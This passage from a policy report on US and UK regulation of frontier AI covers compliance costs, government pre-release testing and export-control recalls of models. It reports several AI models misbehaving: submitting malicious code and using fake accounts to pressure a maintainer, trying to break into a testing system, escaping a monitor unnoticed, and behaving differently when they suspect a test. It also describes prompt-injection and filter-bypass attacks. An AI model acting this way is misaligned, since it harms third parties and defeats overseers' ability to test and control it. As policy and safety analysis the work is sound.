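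The study is good evidence that an early rule can do lasting and largely unseen damage. It did not measure the value of the added privacy, so it can't show whether the law's benefits outweighed its harms. Its estimates of the size of the damage also transfer poorly to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including hobbyists who offered a free app and had no lawyer. The state AI laws impose their full duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and having to publish a framework is unlikely to put such companies out of business. The study is more relevant to the AI Act, which has no revenue test, and to any future law that lowers the thresholds.

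Estimates for AI laws are much smaller, but they are forecasts rather than measurements made after the fact. For *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models to estimate the work that New York's RAISE bill would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate is $562,000, about 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. The bill has changed since then, and language models are an odd source for such a figure. The estimate also leaves out the dangerous-capability tests, which cost far more than the paperwork, although the leading developers already ran such tests before the law required them to describe the results.

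The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance for a high-risk use, such as software that sorts job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. That percentage is a poor guide to the cost for a frontier model, because the work of writing a risk assessment does not grow in proportion to the model's cost. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. This estimate is more useful for frontier developers because it is a fixed cost for the company, but their quality management systems would be more elaborate.

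Even if the true cost of New York's paperwork were ten times the estimate, it would be about 1% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Costs are low partly because these laws require so little. None of the three states makes a company wait for approval, and a delay of several months could cost a leading developer far more than any report.

Low fines may be a greater weakness than high costs. If the state discovered one violation in four, a developer that skipped $562,000 of work would face an expected fine of at most $250,000 for a first violation. A company that cared only about money would not comply. In practice, developers would also worry about their reputations, but that would deter them only if outsiders could find out what they failed to report.

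## How government teams test models before release

Under disclosure laws, officials depend on what a developer looks for and reports. Some governments also examine models themselves, through CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it did most of the work described here under its old name.

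By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

### From the access agreement to publication

An evaluation starts with an agreement, because neither team can require a developer to share a model. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover joint research and testing before and after release, and allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the renegotiated agreements as updated memoranda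 of understanding.

The announcement gives no minimum period for testing and no penalty for a company that declines. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website later that month, without explanation.

The developer next supplies a version of the model, which often differs from the one customers will get. Testers usually want the safeguards off, because a model that refuses to attack a hospital's network may still be able to do it, and a user may later find a way round the refusal. Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on models they give CAISI. The testers then connect the model to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again.

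The testing team chooses which dangers to examine. CAISI concentrates on national security, and specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. These specialists may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no company is allowed to know. AISI tests a model's hacking, chemical and biological abilities, and whether it sabotages work or escapes human control.

Much of the testing is automated. A program gives the model a task, records what it does and scores the result. It usually repeats each task several times because the model may act differently on each attempt. Experts do the work that is harder to automate, such as looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The team also gives earlier models the same tasks for comparison, since a score is hard to interpret on its own.

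At the end the team reports to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Access agreement | Both sides, and the developer may decline |
| Version, level of access and timing | Mainly the developer |
| Choice of dangers | Testing team |
| Automated tests, expert attacks, comparison with earlier models | Testing team |
| Report to the developer | Testing team |
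| Fixes and release date | Developer |
| Publication | The team and its government, though the developer can publish its own account |

The government therefore controls the middle of the process and the developer controls both ends.

### Tests that changed a product

Tests of safeguards in 2025 led to the clearest fixes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a web browser and can log in to websites for its user. CAISI studied an early version and then attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI thought were harmless because of other protections. CAISI's staff got past those protections by adding a hijacking attack, in which text planted by an attacker gives the agent new instructions. They could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that September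 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by trying to get past them. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with the refusals removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or retrained filters. Anthropic described a similar exercise with both governments. The testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed a conversation could get it past an early filter. Another of their attacks disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching them.

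These accounts show that government teams can find serious flaws that a well-funded company has missed. But the companies wrote the accounts themselves, and a company has little reason to publicise a warning it ignored, so the accounts can't show how often developers act on what testers tell them.

### Measuring the hacking ability of Mythos Preview

AISI tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the April results, reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a hacker must retrieve a protected piece of data. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

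AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is only limited evidence of progress, because a gap of at least three would turn up by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because no model had finished that network before. The practice networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the scores may overstate what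 the model could do to a well-protected hospital.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for flaws in software. It announced the restriction and the model together, before AISI published any results, so outsiders can't tell whether the government's test influenced the decision.

### When the test itself went wrong

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two practice networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, as was standard in its tests at the time.

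In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

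Testers may underestimate a model if they test it without internet access, which an attacker would have, but testing it with access can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Government testing therefore creates some risk, and a law that required more of it would also need to set security standards for the testers.

### What a clean result proves

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. If a model can break into a hospital's network on 2% of attempts, testers who run ten attempts have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who runs 100 has an 87% chance of getting in at least once.

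If a model fails every one of n independent attempts, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every attempt at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% after ten attempts, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000, at 95% confidence. Long simulated attacks are slow, so testers tend to run few of them. Counting completed steps helps, because a model that regularly gets through 22 of 32 steps is close to success even if it never finishes.

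The formula also assumes that attackers will use the model exactly as the testers did, but they may have better software, more computing power or a new way of prompting it. Models are also improving quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A regulator that accepted a test result for a year would be relying on a comparison with outdated attackers' tools.

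Some tests are too easy. The private evaluator METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Scores can also be too high because models cheat. AISI caught one model running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system during a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve.

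Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret than tests of ability. AISI checked whether early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research unprompted, and found no examples. This result is reassuring about the tasks tested, but much less informative about how a model would behave when working for days inside a company, with access to real systems and colleagues who trust it.

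### Too late and too short

Even a perfect test before release can come too late for a model already in internal use, like the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before deployment remain necessary but should no longer be the main form of control. It recommends relying more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

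*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, describes a letter in which the Indiana Republican asked the Treasury secretary about federal oversight of models that companies have not released. He pointed out that several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as the source of the Hugging Face attack. Such risks begin on the first day a company uses a model internally, so an agreement that gives testers access only shortly before a public launch lets them in too late.

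An earlier draft of the June executive order would have allowed 90 days for voluntary testing instead of 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former official told CyberScoop that past government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Agencies now felt ready to test models on their own.

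Thirty days is enough to run many tests but may not be enough to understand the results. AISI's July exercise lasted four days. The institute published its first report on the incident a week later, but did not publish its study of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way until 23 October. Under a 30-day limit, the developer could have released the model nearly two months before the testers understood what had gone wrong.

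### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural test is meant to predict what a model will do in ordinary use, which is difficult if the model can tell that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports on one alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the same figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

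The 96% figure counts cases where the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, which does not necessarily change what it does. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect by looking for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, an omission cheema (2026) objects to in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

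A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly weaken the evidence from those tests. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, they can rule out a misbehaviour rate above 0.3%. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96% of the time, only 40 runs are informative, and the testers can rule out only rates above about 7%. Nobody knows where Mythos 5.2 falls between those two cases. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

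Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model thinks the situation is simulated; otherwise a developer could explain away almost any bad result.

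A failed test can therefore justify delay or further safeguards, but a pass on a behaviour test should not by itself entitle a developer to release a model. The regulator also needs access to the model's internals. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked whether it behaved worse. An outside team can't repeat that experiment if it can only send the model messages. Tests of ability are less affected by whether a model suspects it is being tested, since a model that takes over a practice network has shown that it can. But a model that suspects a test could still hide an ability by failing on purpose.

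Monitoring after release, the natural supplement to pre-release testing, is also becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one test, AISI asked models to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

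### The pause in CAISI's reports

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that report and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government.

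Five months later the reviews had not resumed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August, however, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) that the centre's latest work on Chinese models included no findings on propaganda and censorship, which implies that some of that work was still being published. On 24 November the centre also released a draft on methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person with a task such as making a weapon.

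Government teams have reasonable security grounds for withholding test results. If they publish that a model can find flaws in hospital software, thieves and hackers learn which model to steal or jailbreak, and a description of a successful attack gives criminals a method. Some tests use classified information. Companies may also give more access if they trust the testers to keep results confidential.

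When testers keep everything secret, other researchers can't repeat the tests, find mistakes in them or compare models. Readers can see how weak the evidence is for the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones only because AISI published the number of attempts. Without independent test results, hospitals and other buyers have to rely on what developers write about their own products. Secrecy also makes political pressure on the testers harder to detect. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that more of its research would strengthen American AI developers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also credits CAISI with publicly comparing Chinese and American models. In September 2025, for example, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly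 malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Testers can publish a great deal without helping attackers. AISI gave success rates for Mythos Preview without releasing the attacks, and OpenAI described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after fixing them. In its December work, AISI withheld one developer's name and called its model "Derwent". Security concerns justify removing details, delaying some reports and keeping classified findings secret, but not a general halt to publication.

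The rules for testing are also largely undisclosed. MeriTalk reports that by August the White House had completed the voluntary framework required by the executive order, but had not disclosed its contents or when companies would start using it. A group of senators asked for a public process set out in law. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework and received 132 pages of records, which revealed only a small part of it. Without knowing the standards, developers can't prepare properly for the tests, and the public can't judge whether the standards are strict enough.

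### Advising and compelling

CAISI and AISI have only advisory powers. If either team found that a new model could break into hospitals' computer systems, it would tell the developer and could warn other parts of government. The developer could then add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead. Transformer concludes that American testing has little influence on what happens to models.

A regulator that can compel developers to cooperate does not depend on their goodwill. It can demand a particular version of a model, such as the one the developer's staff already use, and records of how it has behaved. It can also decide how long testing lasts and attach consequences to the result. The European Commission has had part of this power since August 2026. It can require a company to provide access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. It can also appoint independent experts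 to examine the model and fine a company that refuses access.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to ABC News. It buys the cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't refuse to take part or send a specially strengthened one. Testers can similarly obtain a downloadable AI model themselves, and CAISI needed no agreement to examine DeepSeek's. But they can't buy or download an unreleased model, so without a legal right of access the government sees only what the developer hands over.

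Making tests compulsory could make some of them worse. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and turn off individual safeguards, but a company might resist such requests if the testers could fine it for what they found. Cooperative research is therefore worth continuing alongside compulsory tests, but it shouldn't replace them, because a developer with something to hide is the most likely to decline to cooperate.

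## Government power to delay, stop or recall a model

CAISI and AISI can only advise, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous model off the market needs a further power. In June 2026 the American government used such a power for the first time, forcing two Anthropic models offline three days after their launch. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models.

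### Four kinds of stopping power

The main powers differ in who has to prove something and in what happens if officials do nothing. Laws vary, but the powers usually work as follows:

| Power | Who must prove what | Deadline | Appeal | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | The company shows that its product is safe enough | Often none that binds officials | Against a refusal | The product stays off the market |
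| Fixed review period | Officials find grounds to object | A set number of days | Against an objection | The company may release |
| Emergency stop | Officials show imminent severe harm, often after they have acted | The order should expire within days or weeks | Fast court review | The order lapses |
| Recall | Officials show that a product in use is dangerous or breaks the rules | The company must comply by a set date | Against the recall order | The product stays in use |

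American drug law has used both an approval requirement and a fixed review period. Since 1962, the FDA has had to approve a new drug before it can be sold, so a slow or understaffed agency can keep a drug off the market without ever rejecting it. Under the earlier 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey repeatedly restarted that period while reviewing thalidomide, so a fixed period protects a company only if the law limits how often officials can restart it.

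Emergency stops can also last a long time, and one without an expiry date can become a second approval process. The Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX before it carried passengers, then grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months.

A developer can recall a model that runs on its own computers more easily than a carmaker can recall a car, because the carmaker has to find the owners. Recalling a model that people have downloaded is practically impossible.

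### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

The American events began in April, when Anthropic chose to limit the release of Mythos Preview. No law required this, and no official had to approve it. But the announcement alarmed Washington, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a left-leaning think tank, traces the June order to it. Trump settled on 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

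Executive Order 14409 of 2 June describes a three-step process, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the US National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. A model that could help design a biological weapon but had no special hacking skill would fall outside the process.

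The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order puts no limit on the partner stage. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, also pointed out that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies.

The order sets a fixed review period but gives it no legal force. Developers don't have to take part, officials gain no power to object when the time is up, and companies gain no rights that they could enforce in court. Under the order, a company may release its model even if officials object. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier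 Model Security*, expected softer pressure, warning developers that they might lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners if they didn't take part.

### How two models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few security partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

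Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it had never sent one as broad as this, which covered every foreign national.

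The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed export" doctrine, which counts showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it, even if both people are in California. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* describes how the doctrine treats access to a model like access to controlled technical knowledge.

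Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law was poorly suited to the danger. American hospitals and software makers lost models they were entitled to use, and if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept access.

Dawn reports that export control experts also doubted the department's authority to act. Anthropic's customers send requests to a model on the company's computers and never receive the model itself, and the regulations do not control such remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle whether the department had that authority.

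On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability, and what criteria and timeline would govern the models' return.

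Lutnick had combined an emergency stop with a recall but set no expiry date, so the restrictions would have continued indefinitely if officials had done nothing more. The government didn't have to prove anything to a judge, and it was up to Anthropic to apply for a licence. American export control law also exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review.

The government's evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 was suspended. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published its evidence,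 so outsiders can't determine whether the company is right. But its claim is specific enough for officials to refute if it is wrong.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a legal power to block unsafe models. It argued, however, that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every developer, stop essentially all new releases. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, the approval protected Anthropic from government action for three days.

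Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often.

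In exchange for an end to the recall of two models, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

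Before the launch of GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The published accounts mention no legal basis for the request.

OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the full release for 9 July after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

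| Model and users | Restricted from | Available from | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, listed organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Fable 5, general public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6, general public | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

All three delays were shorter than the 30 days in the executive order. The figure for GPT-5.6 understates the length of the review, because officials had begun examining the model before 26 June.

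A delay of a few weeks matters more in AI than in most industries. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks models can complete grows by about 10% in 19 days, 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90 days. The cut from 90 days to 30 was therefore a substantial concession to developers. If a regulator took 90 days to reach a decision, rivals would already have overtaken the model under review.

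### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it. Protect Democracy's lawsuit later led to the release of only a small part of it.

Reporters have learned some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days and requires secure storage and detailed logs. Several administration officials, rather than a single office, review the model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the hacking test and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself.

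Hiding the test questions makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. It is much harder to justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can object. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, noted that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. Researchers therefore may not know whether the model they are training qualifies for review.

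Secrecy also affects competition, because companies that know the rules can plan their training and launch dates around them, while others may discover the rules only when they are ready to release a model. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials discussed the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from these talks. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework.

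Reviews have continued since June. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Outsiders can't count the cases, because the government doesn't publish its requests and developers don't have to reveal them. The delays that became public, of 13 to 19 days, may or may not be typical.

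### The dispute over de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. Ball, who is much more sceptical of regulation, reached a similar conclusion. In June, before the export controls, he wrote that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

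The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Ball also favours a federal law on frontier models, but he doubted that intelligence agencies could make a model safer in 30 days.

The administration's defence relies partly on section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that a 30-day review would let companies comply without delaying releases and would apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, not because officials were becoming stricter in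 general.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the June letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications go through. He also told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

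Under the June letter, Anthropic needed a licence to serve Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, which is licensing in the literal sense. The letter had a statutory basis, although it is doubtful whether the statute covers models that customers use remotely. The June order did not forbid this use of the statute, because its disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorises and another section preserves departments' existing powers.

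GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. OpenAI could legally have refused, and Axios reports that it had been working with officials since before the action against Anthropic, so it may not have agreed out of fear. But it had just seen that action, and Kessler later made the threat explicit. Sacks's promise was also not kept the first time it applied, since a planned public launch became a limited preview, although officials had not finished the framework by then.

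The charge is therefore largely right about the most capable models, whose developers need the government's consent in practice even though the order calls the process voluntary. It is wrong about most other models, which nobody has to submit. The more serious defect is that AI developers have no public standard to meet and no reliable way to appeal. The 1962 drug law also forbids sales without approval, but it specifies what companies must prove and lets them challenge a refusal.

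### Two rules-based alternatives

Anthropic (2026) published a proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would assess their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review each assessment. ARI's plan for a federal law includes an emergency order.

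| | Letter of 12 June | Anthropic's proposal | ARI's emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Feared use by foreign military intelligence | Missing or inadequate assessments, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who acts | Commerce secretary | A government agency, perhaps only through a lawsuit | Senior officials in offices named by statute |
| What they can stop | Access by foreign nationals | Further releases and, in extreme cases, existing use | Development, internal use or release |
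| Time limit | None | A set period for urgent measures, unless a court upholds them | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
| Court's role | Very limited | Expedited review, or a ruling before most remedies | Requires substantial evidence |

In the essay that Anthropic released alongside its proposal, Amodei compares AI with aviation and names the FAA as an example to follow. But the proposal is closer to a recall power backed by compulsory inspections than to FAA certification. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer could release a model without waiting for approval, and the model would stay on the market unless the agency found a violation and acted.

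Anthropic lists several optional limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine. One would let the agency act only on a missing report, an inadequate evaluation, or a danger found by the developer or evaluator, and not on its own assessment of a risk. This would probably have ruled out the June suspension, which rested on the government's own judgement. But if the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a foreign group could make a released model attack hospitals, the agency would have to wait for the developer or an evaluator to confirm the danger, even if it had only hours to act.

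Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. The thresholds partly address that accusation, since small companies would be exempt. But a mid-sized rival that had just crossed them would have to hire evaluators and write risk reports, while Anthropic already has staff for that work.

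ARI's order would take effect at once but lapse unless the government petitioned a court within 72 hours. If the government did, the order would stay in force while judges considered the case quickly, but only for a fixed period. A judge could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and either side could appeal.

Under this rule, the June letter would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had filed a petition. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington that day. The actual controls lasted 18 days, six times as long. ARI's rule might not have ended them sooner, because a petition would have extended them. But the government would have had to show a judge its evidence within days, including evidence on whether older models could do the same thing.

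Three days is very little time to analyse a model, especially over a weekend, but the government only has to file within that time. A longer limit would let it suspend a product for weeks on a suspicion. Another part of ARI's plan carries a larger risk of abuse. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. That could take much longer than 72 hours, so lawmakers would need to set a deadline for it as well.

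The Center for American Progress cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

### Approval in regular use in China

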